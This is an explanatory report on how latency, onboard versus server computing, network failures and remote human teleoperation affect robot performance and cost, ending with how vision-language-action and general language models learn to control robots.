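With five actions per chunk, steps of 50 milliseconds and a computing delay of two steps, the robot acts on an image that is on average 200 milliseconds old. A plate moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in that time, and the robot had to set a bowl down within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. It succeeded in 40.5 per cent of attempts with the two-step delay, compared with 71.5 per cent with no computing delay. Success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74 per cent. With almost stationary targets, even a 200-millisecond lag reduced success by only a few percentage points.

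Removing the pauses raised the success rate on tasks in which the arm mainly had to keep up with its target. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, success at dropping a package into a moving basket rose from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent. Setting down the bowl also required up-to-date images, and at that delay neither method of computing during the movement reliably restored the success rate.

Wen and colleagues then estimated the delay of four typical installations and measured how often the robot set the bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 metres per second. Each installation used the chunk timing that suited it best.

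| Installation | Delay | Limit on requests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 73 ms | None | 84.5% |
| Own server nearby, Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 20 a second | 95.0% |
| Shared server, 5G | 43 ms | 5 a second | 82.0% |
| Distant data centre | 218 ms | None | 41.5% |

A nearby server did better than the onboard computer, and the distant data centre did much worse than both. This is a serious objection to controlling a robot from far away if it works at a conveyor, but a weak one if it takes boxes from a shelf. The models were trained only on stationary objects, so training them on moving ones might reduce the losses.

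Longer chunks would tolerate longer delays, but the later actions in a chunk become unreliable without new images (*When to Switch*, 2026). In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a large model proposes several chunks ahead of time, and a small, fast network adjusts them to the newest image and picks the best. The large model could then run far away while the small network runs on the robot.

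### *Offload or Overload*

The most detailed comparison on physical robots is *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, March 2026), by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft. The team tested three robots: Stretch 3, a $25,000 wheeled robot with one arm; TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled robot without arms; and a fixed pair of SO-101 arms that cost about $300 each.

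The team fitted the robots with Nvidia's Jetson computers: the Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the Orin AGX with 32 and the Thor with 128. The nearby computers were a DGX Spark workstation and a server with an L4 graphics processor. The robots reached them over Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network. The team used an A100 processor in a Microsoft data centre as the reference.

The tests used five kinds of software. VLMaps built a labelled map from TurtleBot's camera images, and Stretch used GraphEQA to find out whether the laboratory door was open. A navigation program steered TurtleBot around a corner that hid an obstacle. The model π0.5 controlled the two arms as they passed a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds. DreamZero, which predicts future video together with the robot's movements, ran only on recorded video of a frying pan.

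| Test | Orin AGX, onboard | Thor, onboard | A100, data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build the map | 383% longer than A100 | 59% longer than A100 | Reference |
| Time to answer the door question | 511 s | 360 s | 312 s |
| Obstacle avoided | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to compute a chunk, π0.5 | 440 ms | 144 ms | 60 ms |
| Tape handed over and boxed | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| One DreamZero prediction | Does not fit | 19.3 s | 6.2 s |

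Memory was the first problem. Without DreamZero, the full set of programs needs at least 50 gigabytes of memory, more than the Orin AGX has, and DreamZero alone needs over 120. If each program were loaded only when the robot needed it, each load would take many seconds. The smallest computer, the Orin Nano, could run only the navigation program. TurtleBot then avoided the obstacle in just 70 per cent of attempts because map updates sometimes took up to half a second.

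On the Orin AGX, π0.5 ran so slowly that the arms used up their stored actions before the next chunk was ready, so they moved jerkily and often failed to pick up the tape or pass it across. In 20 attempts on each computer, successes fell from 16 to 6, a drop too large to be due to chance. The Thor did as well as the data centre, although it took more than twice as long to compute each chunk.

Onboard computers also drained the battery faster. Stretch's sensors and motors draw about 30 watts, and a small circuit board that only sends data to a server adds about 6. At 36 watts, the robot's 216-watt-hour battery lasts six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimated that a large onboard computer could drain the battery up to 160 per cent faster. At that upper limit, the robot would draw about 94 watts and run for 2.3 hours. The smaller Orin AGX would not have helped much, because it used only slightly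 less power than the Thor.

Sending the work elsewhere also added delay, which appeared to lower success. With π0.5 on the DGX Spark, the team added a variable network delay that averaged 10 milliseconds in each direction. Success at the tape task fell from 80 to 70 per cent, and the team based on this their statement that a few tens of milliseconds can lower accuracy by more than 10 per cent. If this test also had 20 attempts, the difference is two failures, which is weak evidence on its own. But obstacle avoidance fell from 100 to 80 per cent with a similar delay, and the simulations by Wen and colleagues are consistent with these results. Replacing the DGX Spark with the faster A100 brought success at the tape task back to 80 per cent.

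The network also needs enough capacity for the video. Three cameras sending images without loss of detail used about 100 megabits per second. Compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5, but the lost detail lowered success by up to nearly 20 per cent. Mapping also got worse with less video data. At full quality, VLMaps identified 59 kinds of object in the laboratory. It found 85 per cent of them with a quarter as many pixels per image, and 71 per cent with one image a second instead of 15.

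### What onboard computing costs a humanoid

The battery result depends heavily on Stretch being such a frugal robot. A computer that draws P_c watts shortens the runtime of a robot that otherwise draws P_0 by the fraction

P_c / (P_0 + P_c)

Xu and colleagues list a power range of 40 to 130 watts for the Jetson Thor, so 100 watts is a reasonable estimate for a computer under heavy load. The humanoid in the table has 1.8 kilowatt-hours of usable energy from a 2-kilowatt-hour pack, as assumed earlier.

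| Robot and activity | Power without the AI computer | Runtime without it | Runtime with 100 W more | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 3 | 30 W | 7.2 h | 1.7 h | 77% |
| Humanoid, standing with light arm work | 300 W | 6.0 h | 4.5 h | 25% |
| Humanoid, walking | 520 W | 3.5 h | 2.9 h | 16% |
| Humanoid, heavy lifting | 1,000 W | 1.8 h | 1.6 h | 9% |

About 2 kilograms of extra battery would restore the runtime that the walking humanoid loses by powering a 100-watt computer. A robot that swaps batteries and works around the clock could instead make one or two more swaps a day. Saving power is therefore a poor reason to take the computer out of a humanoid, though the extra heat may be a greater nuisance in a sealed body.

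The memory limit applies to humanoids as well as to Stretch, and it matters more as models grow. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a model with 9 billion parameters could produce 3.9 chunks a second on a Jetson Thor and 74 on a B100. A model with 81 billion would not fit on the Thor at ordinary precision, but a B100 could still produce almost ten chunks a second. The larger model would fit on the Thor if each parameter were stored in 4 bits, but reading it from memory would still take about a third of a second per chunk, which is tolerable only when little in the scene is moving.

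An Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, can draw 700 watts, so carrying one would cut the walking humanoid's runtime from 3.5 hours to 1.5. That is a good reason to run very large models on a server, even though the robot's battery could easily support a smaller model.

The effect of delay on a humanoid's handling is less certain. Pohland and colleagues used a pair of fixed arms on a table for the tape task, whereas a humanoid's cameras and shoulders move with every step. Local software can correct for some of that movement because joint and tilt sensors measure it directly, but tests on fixed arms are not enough to infer a humanoid's success rate.

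### Sharing a server among many robots

A server that controls one robot is idle most of the time, because the robot needs a new chunk only now and then. Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 could compute a chunk for one robot in 63 milliseconds, or one for each of four robots in a total of 158 milliseconds. When four robots shared the A100, each waited only slightly longer than it would have with its own Jetson Thor.

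At four chunks every 158 milliseconds, the A100 can deliver about 25 a second. That is enough for 25 robots that each need one chunk a second, or only five robots that each need five chunks a second. Real fleets would need some spare capacity, since requests don't arrive in groups of four.

Sharing a processor between different kinds of work is harder. When π0.5 and the mapping program shared the A100 under its default settings, π0.5 took 75 per cent longer to respond. Reserving 90 per cent of the processor for π0.5 reduced the increase to 3 per cent, but the mapping program then took 261 per cent longer per image. For many jobs this is a sensible trade-off, because the robot can use a map that is a few seconds old but cannot wait that long to move its arm.

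Wireless capacity may run out before computing does. Jiang and colleagues assume a Wi-Fi 6 upload rate of 560 megabits per second, which is enough for five robots that each send 100 megabits of video per second. Congestion also makes the delay less predictable. As Pohland and colleagues added robots that each sent about 50 megabits per second, round trips for another device on the network rose to an average of almost 25 milliseconds and varied widely. A warehouse with a hundred humanoids would need many access points, heavier compression or more computing on the robots.

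### When the connection fails

A network that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Those 29 seconds would be almost harmless if they were spread over the shift in gaps of tenths of a second. A robot that has a one-second chunk of actions and normally replaces it halfway through can bridge a gap of up to about half a second with the remaining actions. In a single 29-second failure, the stored actions would soon run out.

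If the connection to an off-board computer fails, an arm on a fixed base can stop and hold its position. A legged humanoid must keep balancing, and if it is carrying a box, it must keep adjusting its grip. The safest design is to have local software lower the load, move the robot out of people's way and wait. This requires some local vision as well as balance, because the robot has to find a clear place to put the box. A server failure could also stop the entire fleet, whereas a broken onboard computer stops one robot.

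The connection protocol can prevent some of the shorter interruptions. The usual internet protocol delivers data in order, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it. Modal (2026), a cloud-computing company, describes a connection it built with Physical Intelligence to link that company's robots to Modal's data centres. The connection uses a newer protocol that avoids many of these stalls, and the model runs in a region close to the robots. Modal, which sells the service, puts the added network delay at 10 to 15 milliseconds.

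Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a vision-language-action model that runs entirely on the robot, for use in places with a poor connection or none. An underground repair crew, for example, could rely only on a robot that does its computing on board.

### Split designs in current robots

Where engineers divide the software matters as much as where they put the server. Jiang and colleagues examined a plan to run π0's large image-reading part on a B100 and its small movement-generating part on the robot. The robot would have to download the large part's intermediate results for each chunk of movements, which takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. With either connection, the split system would be slower than running everything on a Jetson Thor. Separating planning from movement works better because the planner only has to send a short instruction, such as "put the watering can in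 the green bin", which takes almost no time.

Google DeepMind separates planning from action in its software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that breaks a job into steps and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action model that carries out each step. Google offers the planner to developers as an online service (*Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*). The planner can also trigger a stop when someone comes too close to the robot, but this fails if the connection drops, so the robot also needs a local way to trigger a stop.

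On-Device 2, the version for robots without a network, is smaller and currently less capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many degrees of freedom as weaknesses. General manual work involves many unfamiliar tasks, and humanoids have many degrees of freedom. The company evaluated the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and recommends separate low-level controllers for balance and force. Its larger model, by contrast, can control Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom each.

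According to Modal, some of Physical Intelligence's robots have their own graphics processors, while others use a data centre. The company can test models in the data centre that are too large for the robots' computers, so engineers can find out whether a larger model works better before they spend time making it small enough to run on a robot.

Figure has gone furthest in putting the computing on the robot. The original Helix ran on two graphics processors inside the robot, with 7 billion parameters for interpreting the scene and 80 million for movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help. A general AI would probably need far more computing power than that, but it could plan in a data centre while a smaller model on the robot carried out the task. The slowest connection that Jiang and colleagues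 considered would delay each new plan by 273 milliseconds. A robot that needed a plan every five seconds and stood still while it waited would lose only about 5 per cent of its working time to that delay.

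## Robots controlled by people at a distance

In teleoperation, a person takes the place of the distant computer, watching through the robot's cameras and controlling its movements, sometimes from another country. Because the operator has general intelligence, teleoperation gives some idea of what a general AI could do with today's robot bodies. A few companies also sell teleoperation as a service for jobs that robots can't yet do by themselves.

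### How an operator controls a robot

Some operators use leader arms, which are lightweight copies of the robot's arms. When the operator moves a leader arm, each joint in the robot's arm turns to the same angle as the matching joint in the leader arm. The other common method uses a virtual-reality (VR) headset and two hand controllers. A computer tracks the operator's hands and calculates the joint angles that will put the robot's hands in the same positions. The robot's arms may be shorter than the operator's or unable to bend as far, so the robot can't copy some natural movements.

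Hands are harder to match, because many robot hands have fewer fingers than human hands or joints in different places. The system in *A Continuous Teleoperation Subspace with Empirical and Algorithmic Mapping Algorithms* (2019) reduces the readings from a glove to a few quantities, such as how far the fingers spread and curl, and converts these into movements of the robot's hand. Operators of humanoids usually leave balance to the robot's software, which can react much faster.

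Commands take time to reach the robot, and the operator waits again to see the result. Distance causes only part of this delay. Manila is about 3,000 kilometres from Tokyo, and light in an optical fibre makes the round trip in 30 milliseconds. The 2019 glove system had a total delay of 85 milliseconds when it turned objects within the hand, but 735 milliseconds when it picked them up and put them down, mainly because of the robot's firmware. In the 1960s William Ferrell at MIT found that operators who face a noticeable delay move a little, stop to see the result and then move again. A delay of 735 milliseconds therefore adds about 15 seconds to a task with 20 such moves.

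Operators who can't feel what the robot is holding react more slowly when it slips. When an object slips in a person's hand, the fingers tighten within about 100 milliseconds, before the person notices. An operator who sees the slip on a screen needs about 200 milliseconds to react. If the video and the command take another 100, a falling object has dropped 44 centimetres by the time the robot responds. Some leader arms have motors that push back when the robot meets resistance, but they convey the force on the whole arm, not what the fingertips would feel.

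### Speed and success compared with work by hand

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared teleoperation with bare hands on ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. The robot was a pair of arms, with a two-finger gripper for the four simpler tasks and a five-fingered hand for the other six. The team recorded 40 attempts at each task with each method. Each total below is the sum of the average times for the ten tasks, counting only successful attempts.

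| Method | Total time | Compared with bare hands | Successes in 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 137 s | 1 | 397 |
| VR headset | 1,465 s | 10.7 times as long | 309 |
| Leader arms | 1,090 s | 8.0 times as long | 328 |
| Leader arms with force feedback | 990 s | 7.2 times as long | 360 |
| Leader arms with force feedback and AI assistance | 844 s | 6.2 times as long | 394 |

The slowdown varied widely between tasks. Picking up a spoon took 19 seconds by hand and 328 with the VR headset, 17 times as long. Scooping rice with force feedback took 4.4 times as long as by hand. Force feedback reduced the total time by only 9 per cent compared with plain leader arms, but it reduced failures from 72 to 40.

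The team's AI assistance reduced failures to six. The software learned from 500 recorded attempts to estimate whether a movement was likely to fail. When the risk rose, the leader arms nudged the operator towards a safer movement. But handing some control to software doesn't always save time. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) cites a surgical robotics study in which direct control was faster than shared control or full autonomy, although the operators pressed harder on the tissue.

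Eye surgery allows a cleaner comparison, because a robot can hold the same instrument as a surgeon. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, including three eye surgeons and six residents, reached for five targets inside a simulated eye, both by hand and with a remotely controlled robot. All 16 reached every target both ways without injuring the retina or lens, but remote control took three times as long and involved 3.5 times as many separate movements.

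The design of the controls probably caused part of this slowdown. The robot had a speed limit, and the operator had to hold down a button to aim the instrument and release it to move the instrument deeper. Times fell substantially over four attempts and were still falling at the end, so a surgeon with months of practice would probably lose less time.

### Teleoperation as a test of the body

If a capable person can't do a job by remotely controlling a robot, a general AI might not be able to do it with that robot either. Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made this argument in 2023 while defending a forecast written with Ari Allyn-Feuer. Sanders thought that existing robot bodies were not good enough for most human jobs, even with human-level AI. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, have rich senses and use little energy. As evidence, Sanders said that many people around the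 world would gladly control robots for $1 an hour, yet nobody was hiring them.

Sanders was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that the body an AI needs depends on how capable the AI is. Christiano thought a powerful AI could manage with existing bodies, a weak one would need "wildly superhuman" bodies, and one in between could transform the economy even if humanoids cost millions of dollars each. He then explained that by "powerful" he meant well above human level, and that a human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies. The two therefore disagreed less about today's hardware than it first seemed. Christiano considered the matter a digression, because AI that automated research could then drive the automation of physical work.

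In 2026 work on industrial growth, Binder interprets the evidence differently. People have long used remote control in places where they cannot work themselves. Elsewhere, an employer can hire someone on site, so the scarcity of remote operators need not mean that the robots' bodies are inadequate. Binder also argues that teleoperation is clumsy, so the tasks people manage with it are only a lower bound on what the robots' bodies can do.

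By this reasoning, a video of a robot at work is evidence about its body even if a person was secretly controlling it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. In three, all from Figure, the maker stated that the robot was acting autonomously. In five, the maker did not say whether it was. Those five are poor evidence of the robot's intelligence, but they are still evidence of its strength and range of movement. None of the videos can show how often the robot fails, since the makers choose which takes to publish.

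The results of Zhou and colleagues support the idea that a robot's performance under remote control is a lower bound on what its hardware can do. With the same robot arms and hands, there were 91 failures in 400 attempts with VR but only six with assisted leader arms. The VR results alone would have led to a serious underestimate of the hardware. But even the best method took six times as long as bare hands, and these tests can't show how much of that was due to the robot's body.

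Another way to separate the two explanations is to keep the remote operator and replace the robot with a person. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), fifteen volunteers scanned blood vessels from a distance, either through a robot or by guiding another volunteer who held the probe. The total times differed by only 1.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Operators found the vessel faster when scanning in person, because they could stop the probe as soon as the right view appeared. The robot's body was therefore not the main obstacle in this task, but an ultrasound scan only involves moving a probe over skin, and the result might be very different for tying a knot.

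Touch complicates the argument because touch sensors are part of the robot's body. A general AI would not need an awkward controller, and it could run close to the robot to avoid most of the delay. But if the robot's fingers had no touch sensors, the AI would not feel a slipping box any better than the operator does.

A person could test a gripper more directly by holding it in one hand and using it on the spot. If the person worked quickly and well, the gripper would be good enough, and something else would have to explain why teleoperation is slow. To test durability, operators could run robots at paid work for months and record whether each stoppage came from a mistake or a broken part. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra compares humanoids with self-driving cars, where intelligence was also the bigger obstacle. But human drivers had shown for a century that cars could do the job, and humanoids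 have no such record.

### When cheap remote labour pays

The cost of replacing one hour of a local person's work is roughly

c = (n·w + b) / s

where w is the operator's hourly wage, n is the number of operators per robot, b is the hourly cost of the body and s is the robot's speed relative to a person on the spot. The body's cost also has to be divided by speed, because a slow robot is occupied for longer. A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs $3.33 an hour, so $5 is a reasonable illustration once repairs and electricity are included. The table assumes one operator per robot.

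| Speed relative to a person | Free operator | $1 an hour | $2 an hour | $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | $40 | $48 | $56 | $200 |
| One third | $15 | $18 | $21 | $75 |
| Equal | $5 | $6 | $7 | $25 |

At one eighth of human speed, about what plain leader arms achieved, even a free operator can't compete with a local worker who costs $20 an hour. An operator on $1 an hour could compete only if the robot's body cost no more than $1.50 an hour. Low speed is enough to explain why nobody was hiring Sanders's operators, whether the body or the controls caused it. At one third of human speed, an operator on $1 an hour would be slightly cheaper than the local worker.

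Remote control pays for itself much more easily where local workers are extremely expensive or unavailable. In the late 1940s Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago built mechanical arms that let people handle radioactive material from behind a thick wall. Operators at the JET fusion experiment in England later used a two-armed manipulator with force feedback to replace much of the reactor's inner wall. Undersea vehicles, whose support ships may cost tens of thousands of dollars a day, turn valves and connect equipment 3,000 metres down. No diver can work at that depth, and commercial divers rarely go below 300 metres.

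Surgical robots are worth their cost because they let surgeons work precisely through small incisions, though they don't save on wages. Surgeons performed about 2.7 million operations with the da Vinci robot in 2024, usually from a console in the same room, but surgeons can also operate over long distances. In 2001 Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a connection with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. All of these machines show that people can do demanding work through a robot body, but engineers built each of them for a narrow range of tasks.

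### Restocking Japanese shops from Manila

The best-documented service that uses cheap labour abroad restocks drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Since 2022 the Tokyo company Telexistence has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 stores. About 60 people in Manila monitor them around the clock, according to a Rest of World article quoted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a VR headset and helps to recover it. Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded the operators' employer, Astro Robotics, says in Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* that shelf stackers are hard to find in Japan. Fortune (2026) reported that the country's working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades.

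The robots do most of the work by themselves. Nvidia, which supplies some of the technology, says that a busy store needs over 1,000 drinks a day and that the robots restock more than 98 per cent automatically, which implies up to about 20 failures per 1,000 drinks. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* says that operators have to step in about 4 per cent of the time.

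If each robot needs help for 4 per cent of its working time, one operator can look after at most 25 robots, so 300 robots need at least 12 operators at any moment. Sixty people who each work 40 hours a week can keep about 14 on duty around the clock, only about two more than needed. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* gives a maximum of 50 robots per operator, which would require each robot to need help no more than 2 per cent of the time.

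Judging by the same staffing figures, the business depends on low wages. Sixty full-time workers provide about 1.1 hours of labour per store per day. The Robot Report says each robot replaces one to three hours of work a day, so a store at the low end saves no labour when the operators' time is included. The operators earn $250 to $315 a month, or about $1.50 to $2 an hour for full-time work, not far above the wage Sanders imagined.

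| Per store per day | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Local labour replaced, at about $7.50 an hour | $7.50–22.50 |
| Operators in Manila | $2 |
| The same operator hours at the Japanese minimum wage | $8.60 |
| Left to pay for the robot, with operators in Manila | $5.50–20.50 |

The table uses Japan's average minimum wage of 1,121 yen an hour in late 2025, or about $1,300 a month for full-time work. Holistic News gives nearly $2,400 a month, which is too high for a minimum wage. The remaining $5.50 to $20.50 a day, or about $2,000 to $7,500 a year, has to cover the robot, its maintenance and the cost of running the office in Manila. Stores that pay more than the minimum wage would save more.

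The operators work away from the shop, but they don't work from home. Telexistence's job advertisement *VR Operator* offers full-time, part-time and contract positions on site in Makati, Metro Manila. The operators' recordings help to train the AI that may eventually replace them.

The idea of one person assisting many robots is older than the current AI models. MIT Technology Review's *Kindred AI is using human pilots to do what robots can’t* (2018) described six people who helped robot arms grasp objects in warehouses around North America. Machine Learning Times' *Remote-Control Robots and the Limits of AI* (2021) described a man who looked after serving robots in restaurants in Dallas, Sonoma County and Los Angeles from his home in Belmont, California. When a robot got lost, he looked through its camera for a familiar wall or painting and helped it find its position.

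### Remote operators in the home

Homes are harder than stockrooms because the tasks vary more. The robot maker 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned first deliveries for 2026. Contrary Research's *1X* says the company has started initial consumer deployments. For chores NEO has not learned, owners can book a session with a company employee who guides the robot remotely, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today*. OODA Loop notes that 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous at launch. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a VR headset.

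When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's NEO robot under remote control in 2025, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. If an operator works at a tenth of human speed, as in the VR tests by Zhou and colleagues, an hour's worth of housework takes ten hours. 1X's operators are in the United States, according to AI News. At an assumed $20 an hour, those ten hours would cost $200 in wages, far more than a cleaner would charge. The entire $499 monthly fee would pay for only about two and a half hours' worth of housework. The service therefore makes sense as a way to collect training data and cover gaps in the software, but not as a cheap source of labour.

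Remote control also lets a stranger see inside the home. AI News reports that the owner of 1X's NEO robot has to consent each time an operator connects and can end the session at any time, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is controlling it. 1X also promises zones that the robot will not enter and software that can blur faces, according to The Robot Report. Blurring faces would still leave letters and medicines visible, and an operator has to see the room clearly to tidy it.

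Other companies are trying remote labour on a wider range of jobs. WIRED's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* and a summary by FutureParty describe workers at IO-AI Tech in Shenzhen who use headsets, hand controllers and motion-tracking gear to control humanoids from several manufacturers. The robots wash dishes and fold laundry in private homes, stock shelves in shops and operate warehouse equipment. An opinion article in The Robot Report recommends that 1X sell NEO as a body for remote workers in homes, hotels and care facilities. If the operator earned $2 an hour and the robot cost $5 an hour, work that a person does in an hour would cost $70 at a tenth of human speed, or $21 at about a third.

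## Can a general AI learn to operate a robot body?

Teleoperating a robot produces a recording of its camera images and the movements the operator made in response. Engineers use these recordings to train vision-language-action models, which can then control the robot without the operator. Since September 2026, general language models have also controlled robots directly, with few or no examples of the task. Both approaches provide evidence on Binder's claim that a general AI could operate machinery.

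### How a vision-language-action model works

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a tray. The model receives the instruction, the latest image from each camera and the current angles of the robot's joints. It divides each image into patches, often 256 of them, and converts each patch and each word into a list of numbers.

A large vision-language network then combines these lists. Developers usually start with a network trained on a vast number of captioned images from the internet, so it can tell a cup from a tray before it has controlled a robot. A smaller network uses the results to generate an action chunk. In Physical Intelligence's π0, the larger network has 3 billion parameters and the smaller one has 300 million.

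π0 generates movements by a method called flow matching. During training, the computer takes a chunk of movements A from a demonstration and mixes it with random noise ε:

x = sA + (1 − s)ε

where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives x together with the images and the instruction, and has to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the demonstrated movements. Training reduces the average squared error of these predictions. To control a robot, the computer starts with pure noise and follows the predicted change in about ten small steps, which turn the noise into a usable chunk.

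Starting from noise lets the model produce different movements for the same task. Suppose half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right. A network trained to predict the movement directly by minimizing squared error would tend to predict the average of the two routes, which runs straight into the vase. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one.

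*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this type of model to Google's RT-2. Google researchers built it in 2023 by training an existing vision and language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations, which operators had spent 17 months collecting with 13 robots. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could output only one to three commands a second.

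When a robot learns only by imitation, one small mistake can put it in a position that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes become more likely. If the model errs with probability p at each step, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to pT² instead of pT. In the worst case, a job that takes twice as long produces four times as many errors.

Practice can correct some of this. Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6, introduced in November 2025, by having robots attempt each job many times while people stepped in to correct some mistakes. A separate network learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. Movements that brought it closer than expected were labelled "good", and the rest "bad". The main model learned from both, and when the robot is in use, engineers give the model the "good" label so that it produces only that kind of movement. The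 company reported that this training more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks.

Balance is easier to practise in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and a fall does no damage. According to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, Figure trained Helix 02's balance network using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and trial and error in simulation.

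### Planning with one model and moving with another

A general language model can also direct a robot without generating any movements itself. In SayCan, a system that Google released in 2022, a language model chose among skills that the robot already had. The system gave each skill a score:

score = P(skill helps with the instruction) × P(skill would succeed now)

If someone has spilled a drink, picking up a sponge might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility while the robot is in another room, a product of 0.06. Going to the kitchen might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, a product of 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first.

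The language model contributes general knowledge, for example that a rag will soak up a spill and a placemat won't. But the robot can only do what its existing skills cover, and Williams notes that generating the movements turned out to be the bigger obstacle. A vision-language-action model can learn new movements from demonstrations, but it is usually worse at working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, so Google DeepMind and others now combine the two.

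A written instruction such as "pick up the box" also leaves out details the robot needs, such as where to hold the box and how hard to squeeze. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra chose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at a simple test. When it worked from camera images and controlled the arms more directly, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a harder test, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software.

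### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure's Helix 02 performed 61 actions in a row to empty and reload a dishwasher, but The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure had published no error rate. The error rate matters because even if each action succeeded 99 per cent of the time, nearly half of such runs would fail.

Figure was much more open about its next model, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. It rented 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that its robots had never entered, and had a humanoid attempt three chores, 140 times each. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports the results.

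| Chore | What counted as success | Successes in 140 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet straight and covering the bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

An attempt failed if the robot left out even one toy, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety. If there were 14 toys and the robot's success with each was independent of the others, a 40 per cent success rate would mean that it handled each toy correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for each towel is 89 per cent.

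The test Figure calls "zero-shot" used homes, toys, towels and bedding that were new to the model. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that Figure had already trained the model on each chore in other places. The test is still useful, because a household robot that needed fresh training in every home would be very expensive to install.

Figure trained Helix 2.5 first on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities, and then on data from the three chores. A second model with the same design and chore data, but without Index, completed only about 9 per cent of attempts. This is strong evidence that recordings of people can help a humanoid, but weaker evidence that Index is better than other preparation, because the second model had no training before the chore data. A harder test would have been a comparison with a model like Figure's previous one, Helix 02,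 which started from a network already trained on vision and language.

Two competitors were unimpressed. Nikolai Ensslen, a cofounder of the motion-control company Synapticon, took the 44 per cent failure rate as proof that imitation does not generalize at all. That standard is too strict, since the same model worked in many unfamiliar homes. Tony Zhao, who runs the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. His objection is harder to answer. Sunday's model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. At that rate, it would get four in a row right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Figure's towels. However, Figure's robot also had to put the towels in a basket in an unfamiliar home, so the real difference in skill may be smaller.

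The robot was also slow at some tasks. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes videos in which tidying a room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage, which can't be the complete record because the 87 successful towel runs alone would fill more than seven hours at five minutes each.

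### General language models at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two weeks before Figure's test. Within days, people were using it to control robot arms. Williams describes an OpenAI employee who gave it a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting after five attempts. Earlier language models could generally only give instructions to other software, but Astra can specify the positions the gripper should move to.

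机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports two tests that illustrate Astra's strengths and weaknesses. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The bowl leaves several centimetres to spare, whereas the puzzle piece has to go in at almost exactly the right place and angle.

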